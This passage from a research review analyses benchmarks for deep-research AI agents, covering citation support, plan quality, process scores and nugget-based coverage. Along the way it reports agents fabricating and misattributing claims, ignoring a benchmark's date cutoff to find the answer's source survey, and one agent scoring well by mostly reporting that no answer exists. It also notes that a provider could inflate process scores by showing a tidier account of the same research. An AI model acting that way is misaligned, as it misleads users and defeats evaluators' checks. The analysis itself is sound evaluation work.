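Their worked example has seven statements and five sources. Four of the answer's seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 57%. Those four are among ten statement-source pairs in which the source supports the statement, so thoroughness is 40%. Statement 3 cites two sources, but none of the five supports it. Statement 6 cites source 4, which doesn't support it, though another of the five does. FACT would mark the citations in both statements as unsupported. The support matrix also shows that statement 6 needs a different citation, while statement 3 needs new evidence or should be removed.

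The thoroughness score can unfairly penalize sensible citation choices. If five pages support a claim and the report cites only the best one, it gets credit for one of the five claim-page pairs.

The team put 303 questions to public search and research products and recorded the results as of August 27, 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
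| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79% | 13% | 55% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| You.com ARI | 39% | 63% | 0% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. Their text gives 40% for Gemini, but their table gives 50%. The judge's decisions about whether sources supported claims had a correlation of 0.62 with people's decisions on 100 checks, so small gaps between systems mean little.

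The figures for unsupported statements look less trustworthy. They are supposed to be percentages of the statements relevant to the question, and the team measures the share of relevant statements separately. Yet for GPT-5 Deep Research, You.com ARI and GPT-5 with ordinary web search, the relevant and unsupported shares add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require that, so the calculation may contain a mistake. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, so at 58% accuracy, three or four would be correct. But if 97.5% of its roughly seven relevant statements had no support, nearly all the correct citations must have been attached to irrelevant statements.

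The method also gives only limited evidence about fabrication. The matrix covers the sources that the product lists, which may not be everything it read. The team could not open about 15% of the pages and left them out, so a statement that relied on one of them could count as unsupported.

Other work suggests that poorly cited claims often do have support in the sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answered clinical questions and attached verbatim quotes to their claims. Only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had full support in the quotes. When a judge model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Claude had read, the share rose to 85.1%. If the judge was right, most of the claims that lacked full support in the quotes were poorly quoted rather than invented.

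Automatic checkers can disagree badly about whether any source supports a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that summarizes Reddit discussions. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%. Their agreement was moderate on comments quoted in the answer (a kappa of 0.42) but close to chance on comments that the tool had retrieved and not shown (0.09). A checker needs those hidden comments to tell misattribution from fabrication, so published fabrication rates could change a lot with a different checker.

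The measured rate of misattribution also depends on the judge. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, one judge marked 15.9% of 4,649 real citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while another marked 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could mark a citation as wrong when the supporting result appeared only in the body of the paper.

### Finding where the error began

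In a system with several components, a correct citation can disappear long before the final draft. Hirsch and colleagues, whose error rates for single components appeared in the previous section, also traced errors backward from the finished report. They start with a sentence that needs a citation but lacks a supporting one, and look at the component that wrote it. A judge model compares the sentence with the material that component received and checks for four kinds of error, in this order:

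1. Hallucination: the material doesn't fully support the sentence.
2. Uncited input: the sentence depends on material that had no citation when it arrived.
3. Uncited output: the material had a citation, but the component dropped it.
4. Insufficient citations: the component kept some citations but lost one that the sentence needs.

If the judge finds none of these errors, it takes the passages that support the sentence, moves to the component that wrote them and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

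The team applied this to three open systems on 20 tasks. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations. The orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the component that wrote research notes, but its mistakes go straight into the report. In MS-Agent, some final citations pointed to the system's internal notes, using markers that other components could interpret but readers could not.

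The search order biases the method toward blaming the orchestrator. If a research component invents a figure and the orchestrator drops the citation, the search stops at the dropped citation and never reaches the invented figure. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors where the orchestrator did something wrong than as the share that fixing the orchestrator would remove. The method matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62.

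Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes separately. One replaced the research notes with the original snippets, and the other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 tasks, each fix raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 65% to 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gains are promising but not certain.

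### Sources the report never cites

An answer can cite every sentence correctly and still leave out one side of a debate. DeepTRACE takes 168 of its 303 questions from a website that sets out both sides of public debates. It counts an answer as one-sided unless the answer includes at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. Apart from You.com ARI, the deep-research products gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions.

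Some of that comes from following the question's framing. For example, the question of why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels invites a one-sided answer, but a user would still want to know about strong evidence against the premise. The test is also easier for long reports, because a single opposing statement is enough to pass, and GPT-5's answers averaged 142 statements.

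Measuring source recall requires a list of the right sources. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes its lists from published surveys of research fields. The team gave each of 678 surveys to a language model, which wrote a request that the survey would answer. Some requests only name the field in a sentence, while others specify methods or journals. The final benchmark has 100 requests. Each one tells the agent not to use papers published after a cutoff date. Some agents ignored the date and found the original survey, so the team also forbade citing it.

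The score compares the titles of the papers the agent cites with those in the survey's bibliography.

| Agent | References per report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10 | 38.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32 | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The recall figures are very low, but the surveys cite 153 papers on average, so a report with ten references couldn't score much above 6.5% even if every one matched. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure because many of a survey's references support the same points.

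Precision is also flawed, because a good paper counts as a wrong choice if the survey's writers didn't know it or left it out for lack of space. This is especially unfair to the agent when the request names only a broad field and several different bibliographies would be reasonable. OpenAI's sources overlapped more with the experts' choices than Gemini's did, at 38.5%, but the other 61.5% could still include good ones. To find out, specialists would have to read and rate a sample of the unmatched sources, or the benchmark could accept papers from several surveys of the same field.

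### Truth, support and source quality

One of AI-Q's reports on how central banks invest their reserves gives an average duration of about 10 months for the portion held for liquidity and 27 months for the investment portion. Hirsch and colleagues found that these figures came from a different World Bank document than the one the report cited. The figures are probably right and the World Bank is a reputable source, but a reader who follows the link won't find support for them. A single pass-or-fail mark can't show both that the figures are probably right and that the citation is wrong.

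Conversely, a false figure should pass the citation check if the agent copies it accurately from an anonymous blog and links to the post. A source rating like DEER's would flag the blog, but not an official website that published a false figure.

Li and colleagues checked whether cited statements were supported and whether uncited statements in the same reports were true. For OpenAI's agent, the cited page supported 79% of the cited statements. Two Gemini models with web access looked for evidence on each of the agent's uncited statements and voted on whether it was true, and 96% passed. The higher figure doesn't show that the agent is more reliable when it leaves out citations, because the models could use any page they found, while the support check allowed only the cited one. Uncited statements may also be easier.

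Wu and colleagues have a judge model decide whether the report's own citations support a claim, then whether all the available evidence does. The judge could therefore find the World Bank sentence correct even though the report's citations don't support it. Either answer can also be "partial" or "insufficient material", and a page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

A truth check depends on what the checker can find. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions to check a document's central claim by searching for corroboration and confirming that the institution it cites publishes such work. One credible source is enough for a claim to pass. If neither the model's memory nor its searches corroborate the claim, the model labels it misinformation. This is a reasonable way to catch invented statistics, but it would also reject a correct figure if the search missed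 its only source.

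## Plan quality and how it is judged

A well-cited report can still miss part of the request if the agent's plan never covered it. For the Japan task, suppose an agent writes this plan:

1. Find official projections of the population aged 65 and over for 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050.
2. Find how much older people spend on clothing, food, housing and transport.
3. Multiply the two to estimate the size of each market.
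4. Compare the four markets and describe the trends.

The plan is clear and its steps come in a sensible order, but none of them covers older people's willingness to spend or likely changes in their habits, both of which the user asked about. Step 3 assumes that people over 65 will spend as much in 2050 as they do today, so the 2050 estimates could be far off even if every figure in the report has a good source.

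A research plan is at least a sequence of subgoals, but some agents write more detailed plans. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, comes with an agent that has two planning modes. One splits the question into a few sub-questions. The other lists areas to investigate, with the sources the agent expects to use and what would count as success.

"Plan quality" can refer to the plan an agent writes before acting, the steps it actually takes, or the effect of planning on the final result. These can differ a lot. An agent might write the plan above, notice the gap while reading, and look up spending habits anyway, or it might write a complete plan and abandon half of it. Even an excellent plan may not affect the result if one search can answer the question.

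### Grading the written plan

One way to grade a plan is to compare it with an expert's. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, has experts write plans based on the outlines of published papers. It then checks how many of the expert's sub-tasks the agent's plan covers, whether the agent's sub-tasks are correct, and how many of them are redundant. Suppose an expert's plan for the Japan task has 10 sub-tasks and the agent's has 12. Eight of the agent's sub-tasks each match a different one of the expert's, two repeat earlier ones, and two match nothing. On a simple count, coverage is 80% and a sixth of the agent's sub-tasks are redundant.

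Other projects grade plans for scientific studies. These plans set out experiments to run instead of pages to find. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from an existing research plan. *PaperGym* (2026) has a judge model compare plans and score each from 1 to 10 for its value to an average graduate student. It instructs the judge to consider whether the plan specifies what to do, how to do it, and why each step is necessary.

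A plan can meet all these standards and still fail because the information doesn't exist. "Find the government's forecast of clothing expenditure by people over 75 in 2050" is specific and relevant, but there may be no such forecast. A judge who sees only the plan can't tell. Researchers have to look at what the agent does next to find out how well it copes with missing information.

### How DeepHalluBench checks the steps

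Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built DeepHalluBench to check an agent's whole trajectory, which they treat as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarizing. A language model splits the user's request into conditions, the agent's plans into single actions, and its summaries and final report into single claims. For example, a request for full-time research jobs in Seattle contains conditions about the hours, the type of work and the place.

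The benchmark looks for four types of failure. Zhan and colleagues call them all hallucinations, although some are omissions:

- Propagation: the agent plans an action based on an earlier false or unsupported claim.
- Intent: an action departs from the request, or no action addresses one of its conditions.
- Noise-induced: the agent finds relevant material but neglects it while using less relevant material.
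- Grounding: a claim is a fabrication or a misattribution.

The scores are:

propagation = actions built on earlier errors ÷ all actions

intent = (deviating actions ÷ all actions) + (ignored conditions ÷ all conditions)

noise = total penalty for neglected material ÷ worst-case penalty

grounding = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

To assess grounding, the evaluator checks each claim in the report against the pages it cites, and each intermediate claim against everything the agent has retrieved. If a cited claim fails, the evaluator searches the other retrieved pages in case the agent cited the wrong one. It also rechecks intermediate claims that fail, because a note such as "the blog post may reveal the poet's interests" can be a fair inference from earlier findings even if no page says so. The evaluator stores the claims that pass. When it judges an action, it considers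 the request, the earlier actions and the most relevant stored claims.

To find ignored conditions, the evaluator ranks the conditions by their relevance to each action and counts the action as addressing those ranked above the point where relevance drops sharply. A condition is ignored if no action in the trajectory addresses it. This tests whether the agent worked on a condition, not whether it satisfied it. If the user wants full-time work, an agent that searches for full-time jobs but then lists part-time ones could pass. An agent that skips part-time listings as it reads could fail if none of its actions mentions hours.

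The noise score is harder to interpret. The evaluator groups retrieved passages into clusters on the same subject and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. Each ignored cluster adds a penalty:

penalty = cluster size × number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used ÷ cluster rank

The worst case is roughly what the agent would have scored by ignoring the same number of top-ranked clusters. With five clusters of equal size, an agent that ignores only the most relevant one scores 1, the worst possible score, while an agent that ignores the three least relevant ones scores 0. A noise score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored 30% of the material.

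The intent score has a more basic problem, because it adds two ratios with different denominators. If 2 of 40 actions deviate and the agent ignores 1 of 5 conditions, the score is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. This sum can't be read as a percentage, and its maximum is 2. One ignored condition counts as much as eight deviating actions in this example, and as much as even more in a longer trajectory. The two ratios are better read separately, which is how Zhan and colleagues publish them.

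### What the six agents got wrong

| Agent | Ignored conditions | Deviating actions | Actions built on errors | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 |
| Qwen | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 |
| Perplexity | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 |
| Gemini | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 |
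| Salesforce | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 |
| Grok | – | – | – | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 |

The agents rarely deviated from the request, but most left a substantial part of it unaddressed. OpenAI's agent had the most deviating actions and ignored the fewest conditions. Gemini's almost never deviated but ignored nearly a fifth of the conditions. The Japan plan above has the same flaw as Gemini's results, because every step in it is relevant but one step is missing.

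Actions built on earlier errors made up less than 2% of all actions. The 20 trajectories that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand had about 155 actions each, so a task of that length would average at most about three such actions. Even one could do a lot of damage if it came early and sent the agent after the wrong person or market. The team also linked errors into chains for three of the agents. In Gemini's and OpenAI's, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the trajectory. The team inferred many of the links because one claim implied another, so they don't know whether the first error caused the second.

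These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the team chose the queries to provoke errors. It collected 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks, ran two open-source agents on them, and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest average error scores. It made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable questions so that they had no answer. Salesforce's agent may ignore far fewer than 28% of the conditions in everyday requests. The agents' ranking could also change, because the team chose most of the queries for the errors they caused in two particular agents. Half of the 100 queries ask for a short answer, so the rates are not specific to reports.

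The selection also depends on the automatic evaluator. If it wrongly marks the conditions in some queries as ignored, those queries look difficult and are more likely to be included in the benchmark. The evaluator would probably make some of the same mistakes when scoring the six agents.

Zhan and colleagues tested the evaluator's claim checking on two standard fact-checking sets, and it was right 95% and 87% of the time. For the planning checks, which had no such test, two annotators reviewed the 20 trajectories (about 8,800 units), and the team revised the evaluator's instructions after each of three rounds. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. The team seems to have used the same trajectories each time, in which case the 4% is probably too low. Even an error rate of 4% would be as high as the highest rate of deviating actions and more than twice the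 highest rate of propagation, so small differences between agents in those two columns mean very little.

### Does writing a plan help?

Researchers can measure the effect of planning by running the same agent with and without it. Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPLANNER*, trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to write a plan before its first search and revise it later if needed. They then removed the planning stage and retrained the model under the same settings, but they describe the effect on only one question, which asked for the birthplace of someone's father. With a plan, the agent identified the father, looked up his birthplace and answered correctly after two searches. Without one, it combined the two steps, got sidetracked by a man named Evan O'Neill Kane and answered incorrectly.

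For a broader comparison, Fan and colleagues use DeepResearcher, an earlier system that doesn't write an explicit plan. Its training also seems to have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on seven sets of short-answer questions.

| Question set | DeepResearcher, no explicit plan | Explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
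| NQ | 66.4 | 73.8 |
| TQ | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| 2Wiki | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| Musique | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| PopQA | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| Average | 63.4 | 64.4 |

Fan and colleagues take the one-point gain as confirmation that explicit planning makes long tasks more stable. The results on individual datasets only weakly support this. Without NQ, the two averages are nearly identical (62.9 and 62.8). NQ consists mostly of questions about a single fact, where a plan should matter least. On 2Wiki, whose questions require connecting several facts, the version with a plan did six points worse.

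Fan and colleagues' main contribution is a training method. During training, the model was much less certain about its next word when planning than at other stages (an entropy of 0.78 against 0.32). They saw this as a sign of undertrained planning, so they made larger training updates where the model was uncertain. They also gave extra weight to correct attempts that solved harder questions with few searches. The average score rose from 64.4 to 67.1. The higher score doesn't show that the plans improved, because the training rewarded only the right format and the right answer. The uncertainty may also be harmless, since a good plan can begin in many ways while a search command has a fixed form.

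### Sorting failures by type

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) started from the reports. For its benchmark, FINDER, seven experts rewrote the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench to include explicit instructions on scope, length, format and similar matters. They also wrote a checklist of three to five items for each task, 419 items in total.

The team then used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a list of 14 failure types. Five language models proposed labels, which the team merged into 51 concepts and then, with the help of three experts, into the final 14.

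| Stage | Failure types, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning (28%) | Misunderstood requirements 10.6%; shallow analysis 11.1%; narrow scope 0.9%; rigid planning 5.6% |
| Retrieval (33%) | Too little information gathered 16.3%; poor handling 2.3%; poor integration 2.9%; misaligned presentation 2.9%; failure to verify 8.7% |
| Generation (39%) | Redundancy 2.5%; poor structure 2.3%; departure from the specified content 10.7%; weak rigor 4.3%; fabricated content 19.0% |

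Rigid planning, in which the agent keeps to its original steps even when its findings show that it needs new ones, is recorded at 5.6%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often planning caused the trouble, because the same planning mistake can be recorded under several headings. If a report on Japan omits changing habits because no step in the plan covered them, a grader could reasonably choose "too little information gathered" or "departure from the specified content". The OPPO team concludes that agents struggle more with evidence than with understanding the task, but its own analysis found that misunderstood requirements and departures from the specified content tended to occur together.

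A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, applies the labels. For two systems, the team compared its labels with those of human experts using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa. Alpha for the reasoning group was 0.80 for one system and 0.74 for the other. The judge and the experts therefore agree fairly well on the broad group, but these figures don't show whether they agree on what counts as rigid planning.

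DEFT turns failure counts into scores with a cosine. With E failures in a group and |D| tasks:

score = |D| × cos((E ÷ |D|) × π/2)

On 100 tasks, 10 failures give a score of 98.8, 50 give 70.7 and 90 give 15.6. The first ten failures lower the score by about one point and the last ten by about sixteen, so a system can score high despite a fair number of failures. Kimi K2's reasoning score of 93.5 corresponds to 23 failures. Tongyi-DeepResearch's score of 30.9 corresponds to 80, yet the two systems passed almost the same share of checklist items, 67% and 68%. Apparently, either a checklist of what the report should contain misses many of the labeled failures, or the labels are wrong quite often.

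Yu and colleagues worked from trajectories, so their judge could see the searches as well as the report. They separate tool errors, such as typing a web address into a search engine, from research errors. In deep search, the research errors are:

- overlooking evidence the agent has already found
- relying on search snippets without opening the pages
- stopping too early
- following irrelevant leads
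- writing poor queries

The table gives their results for MiroThinker-30B.

| Question set | Steps without a tool error | Trajectories without a research error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75% | 17% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 79% | 45% | 42% |
| GAIA | 28% | 62% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 63% | 72% | 73% |

Tool errors had little to do with success. On GAIA, almost three quarters of the steps contained one, but the agent usually recovered and got 63% of the answers right. By contrast, the share of trajectories free of research errors was within three points of accuracy on every set. Yu and colleagues take this to confirm that their error types are valid. The match could also arise if the judge could tell which answers were wrong and assigned errors to explain them, but this would be only part of the explanation, because the same judge found errors in many of GPT-5-mini's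 correct runs on XBench-DS.

Their figures suggest that reports with fabricated claims are also more likely to drift from the user's instructions. For the agent that ran on GPT-5, 20 of the 25 reports with fabricated claims had drifted, compared with 31 of the other 75. An agent that drifts from the task may be more likely to fabricate claims, or a judge that has found one serious fault may be more likely to see another.

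### Does the process matter if the result is right?

The case for scoring only the final report is fairly strong. The user reads the report and may never see the plan. If two reports are equally accurate, complete and well sourced, there seems little reason to give the one with the tidier search a higher score. Agents can also fix a weak plan as they work, and penalizing the original plan would then count a mistake that never reached the user.

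The usual argument for judging an agent's process as well as its result is that a bad process can produce a right result that may not be repeated. More than half of GPT-5-mini's correct answers on XBench-DS came from a bad process. In a more extreme case, Salesforce's agent had the highest accuracy, 40%, on the 50 short-answer queries in DeepHalluBench without answering any answerable question correctly. Half of the queries had no answer, and the agent scored well by reporting that it had found none on 80% of all queries. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would reveal this without examining the process, so the case is partly an argument for better outcome scores.

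The reply is stronger for reports, because they have no answer key and some of their statements are only as reliable as the search behind them. If a report says that no official forecast of older people's transport spending goes beyond 2040, the reader needs to know whether the agent looked for one, which no citation can show.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine process and result in one score:

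utility = correct (1 or 0) × efficiency^a × reasoning quality^b

The exponents a and b are weights. A wrong answer scores zero, however good the research was. Efficiency falls as the agent takes more resource-intensive steps, with an extra penalty for consecutive steps that bring it no closer to the answer. Reasoning quality combines support for the claims with how quickly the agent recovers from misleading pages. On the team's own test set, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 65.8% of questions correctly and had a utility of 0.65, while AgentFounder answered 60.1% correctly and had a utility of 0.81.

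Those figures don't fit the formula if they are averages over all tasks. AgentFounder would need an average utility of 1.35 on the tasks it solved, but its efficiency and reasoning quality were only 0.88 and 0.91. The published averages may cover only solved tasks, in which case wrong answers don't lower them. The efficiency measure counts a step as useful only if it retrieves text closer to the correct answer than anything before it, so opening a second source to confirm a figure may not count. Because the measure needs the correct answer, it can't score an open-ended report.

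Another measure from Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating planning. They give an agent the opening part of a correct solution and find the smallest share it needs to succeed reliably. On 50 very hard tasks, AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 both solved 4% unaided, but AgentFounder needed an average of 22% of the solution, while DeepSeek needed 35%. The difference suggests that AgentFounder was better at continuing from a good start, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

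The MiroMind Team (2026), in *MiroEval*, scores the process for open-ended tasks, without an answer key:

process = α × research quality + (1 − α) × agreement with the report

The published scores are consistent with α = 0.5. A judge model scores research quality on breadth, depth, how well the agent refines its conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. It scores agreement by checking whether the report includes the research findings, whether the report's conclusions trace back to the research, and whether the agent dealt with contradictions. Across 13 systems, process scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the quality and accuracy of the reports, and the team calls process a reliable predictor of the outcome.

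Part of that correlation is built in, because half of the process score depends on the report. Recalculating from the published scores for the 70 text-only tasks gives a correlation of 0.86 for the full process score and 0.78 for research quality alone, so most of the relationship remains. However, the sample is only 13 systems, and three of them are versions of MiroMind's own agent, which ranked first. The correlation is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show that a poor process score for one report is a good reason to distrust that report.

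Qwen's agent shows why it is worth scoring research and outcome separately. It ranked third of the 13 agents on research quality and ninth on outcome, and its research agreed least with its reports. Apparently the research was good but much of it was missing from the reports, which a developer would want to know. For someone choosing between finished products, the quality of the reports should still count for more.

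### Hidden reasoning and alternative plans

All the process scores depend on how much of its work an agent shows. Grok's web interface doesn't display its planning, so three of Grok's cells in the DeepHalluBench table are empty. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the other commercial agents' trajectories from web pages, and describe the reconstructions as stand-ins for the process that the provider exposes.

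This could distort the comparison between agents. If two agents do identical research, but one lists every search and the other shows only a short summary, the second will seem to ignore more conditions. Some of the gap between OpenAI's 4% and Gemini's 19% could come from differences in what the two products display. *MiroEval* has the same problem. When its judge tried to trace the reports' conclusions back to the visible research, the best system scored 63 out of 100 and the worst 37. The team says the cause could be unstated reasoning, unlogged steps or hallucination. If customers began to choose agents by process scores, a provider could raise its score by showing a neater account of the same research. Open agents avoid much of this problem because researchers can log their searches and page visits directly.

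Even with a full record, there may be several good plans. The two Japan reports that Wu and colleagues compared, one built on scenarios and the other on consumer groups, would need different plans, and each plan would look incomplete if judged against the other. A benchmark that grades against one expert's plan, or against a rubric that a model derives from it, therefore risks penalizing good alternatives. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tries to limit this problem by telling the judge that the expert's solution is only one of several acceptable approaches. It is unclear how closely a judge model follows that instruction when it is also shown the expert's solution.

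Judging a plan against the conditions in the request is safer. A plan for the Japan task that ignores willingness to spend is deficient whether it uses scenarios or consumer groups. Beyond that minimum, the best evidence that a plan score is valid would be that it predicts better reports. Researchers could write several plans for the same task, have judges score them, and then have one agent carry out each plan several times. If the plans with higher scores didn't lead to better reports, the judges would be grading how well the plans read.

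## Summarisation and what it leaves out

In answer summarization, the agent condenses the material it has retrieved into an answer. Even an agent that plans well and finds the right page can leave the most important figure out of its report. Researchers can attribute a missing fact to summarization only if they know the agent found it.

Suppose a good report on Japan's elderly market needs 20 facts. The agent's searches find 14 of them, and its report contains 9. The searches missed six facts, and the summarization lost another five. The team behind *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research tasks, scored seven models on 24 tasks for how much of the required knowledge they retrieved and how much their finished reports contained, then divided the average report score by the average retrieval score. In the Japan example, that gives 45% ÷ 70%, or 64%.

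The ratio can understate losses, because a model may also include facts it learned in training. If two of the nine facts came from training, the report kept only 7 of the 14 facts found in the searches, or 50%. The team also tracks retention for individual criteria, which should reduce this problem.

If a benchmark treats everything on a cited page as retrieved, missing facts that the model never saw will look like failures of summarisation. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on a model called Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, whose median length was 585 characters. It opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

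Two reports can contain the same facts even though one is much easier to read. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise reports, therefore scores presentation separately from comprehensiveness and factual support.

### Faithfulness and coverage

A summary can add claims its sources don't support or omit facts the reader needs. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved material supports. Coverage is recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes.

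Treating every statement as equally important can easily distort both measures. A wrong figure for the total size of Japan's elderly market would then count the same as a wrong founding date for a furniture company. *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing measures of factuality tend to be insensitive to false or missing key information.

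A report can also keep a figure but lose the condition attached to it. For example, a source might predict that older people's spending on housing will rise by 10% if rents keep rising, while the report simply predicts a 10% rise. A loose coverage check would pass this report, though a strict faithfulness check should fail it. An agent that reads only snippets may never see the condition. The claim-smoothing study tested giving two agents the full text of the documents their earlier reports had cited, and adding instructions on expressing the right degree of certainty. Both agents improved most when they had both the documents and the instructions.

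High coverage can also hide poor faithfulness. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 finance questions, scores answers against a rubric and then audits them for hallucinated claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest rubric score, but it lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth place. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. When the team repeated the evaluation on 100 questions, scores typically varied by about a quarter of a point. DeepSeek's loss is therefore far too large to be noise, but the order of systems with similar scores may not mean much.

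### How nugget scoring works

The standard way to measure coverage comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems organized by the US standards agency NIST. TREC assessors first scored answers by nuggets in 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the method, which works like this:

1. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists the facts that belong in a good answer. Each nugget has to be specific enough for a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer contains it.
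2. The assessor marks each nugget as vital, meaning that an answer can't be good without it, or okay, meaning that it is useful but optional.
3. The assessor reads each answer and marks the nuggets it contains, going by meaning and not by wording.
4. The marks give a recall score.

Two simple versions of the score are:

vital recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets

overall recall = nuggets in the answer ÷ all nuggets

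Suppose a company asks how the market for older people's housing in Japan will change by 2040, and an assessor lists ten nuggets. One system writes 150 words and another writes 1,500.

| Nugget | Type | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people over 65 in 2040 | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Average spending on housing today | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Share who own their homes | Vital | Yes | Yes |
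| Growth in the number living alone | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated market size in 2040 | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Main assumption behind the estimate | Vital | No | No |
| Cost of adapting a home | Okay | Yes | Yes |
| Differences between regions | Okay | No | Yes |
| Number of care-home places | Okay | No | Yes |
| Number of vacant houses | Okay | No | Yes |
| **Overall recall** | | **60%** | **90%** |
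| **Vital recall** | | **83%** | **83%** |

The long answer gains 30 points of overall recall from three optional facts, but it still omits the assumption behind the estimate, which the company needs before it can rely on the number. If the estimate comes after a thousand words on the history of pension policy, most readers would be better off with the short answer.

Precision would show the difference. If the short answer makes 8 statements and 6 match nuggets, its precision is 75% and its F1 score is 0.67. If the long one makes 45 and 9 match, its precision is 20% and its F1 is 0.33. This is harsh on the long answer, because some of its other 36 statements may be useful facts that the assessor didn't think to list. Pradeep and colleagues measure only recall, but the TREC evaluation they studied limited answers to 400 words, so systems couldn't gain much by padding. A benchmark for long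 reports needs some other check on length, or at least a separate figure for vital recall.

### Automatic nuggets and human assessors

Pradeep and colleagues automated the whole procedure in a system called AutoNuggetizer. One tool judges which documents are relevant. GPT-4o then goes through the relevant ones and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long. Finally, a language model labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. "Supported" means that the answer contains the nugget, regardless of citations.

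The system was tested in TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-based answering, which used 301 questions from Bing's search logs. In one version of the task, every system received the same 100 search results and only had to write the answer, which removed most of the influence of retrieval.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compares the automatic scores with scores from a mostly manual process, in which people edited the machine's nuggets and did all the matching. The two resulting rankings agreed well for a sample of 21 questions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.783. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, the rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs.

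The fuller study by Pradeep and colleagues also found strong agreement on which systems were better, especially when people prepared the nuggets and the model only matched them to answers. The model also seemed stricter than the human assessors about whether an answer contained a nugget. If it is equally strict with every system, the scores fall but the ranking doesn't change.

Scores for individual questions are much less reliable. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and the published example lists five nuggets from the automatic process and five from the manual one, with the labels for the same answer. Giving half a point for partial support produces these scores:

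| Process | Recall on the five nuggets | Recall on the vital ones |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 60% | 62.5% (of four) |
| Manual | 20% | 100% (of one) |

The answer scores three times as high with the automatic nuggets if all five count, but much lower if only the vital ones do. Five nuggets are just a sample of each list, so the gap may be smaller for the full lists. Both processes produced reasonable facts, and they differ mainly in which facts they include and which they call vital. These differences can average out over many questions, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to know why an agent failed on one question. Pradeep and colleagues say that agreement on single questions still needs work.

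### ResearchQA

People had to read documents and write nuggets for each TREC question. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses survey articles, in which experts have already condensed the research on a topic. The benchmark has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and about 160,000 criteria for grading answers.

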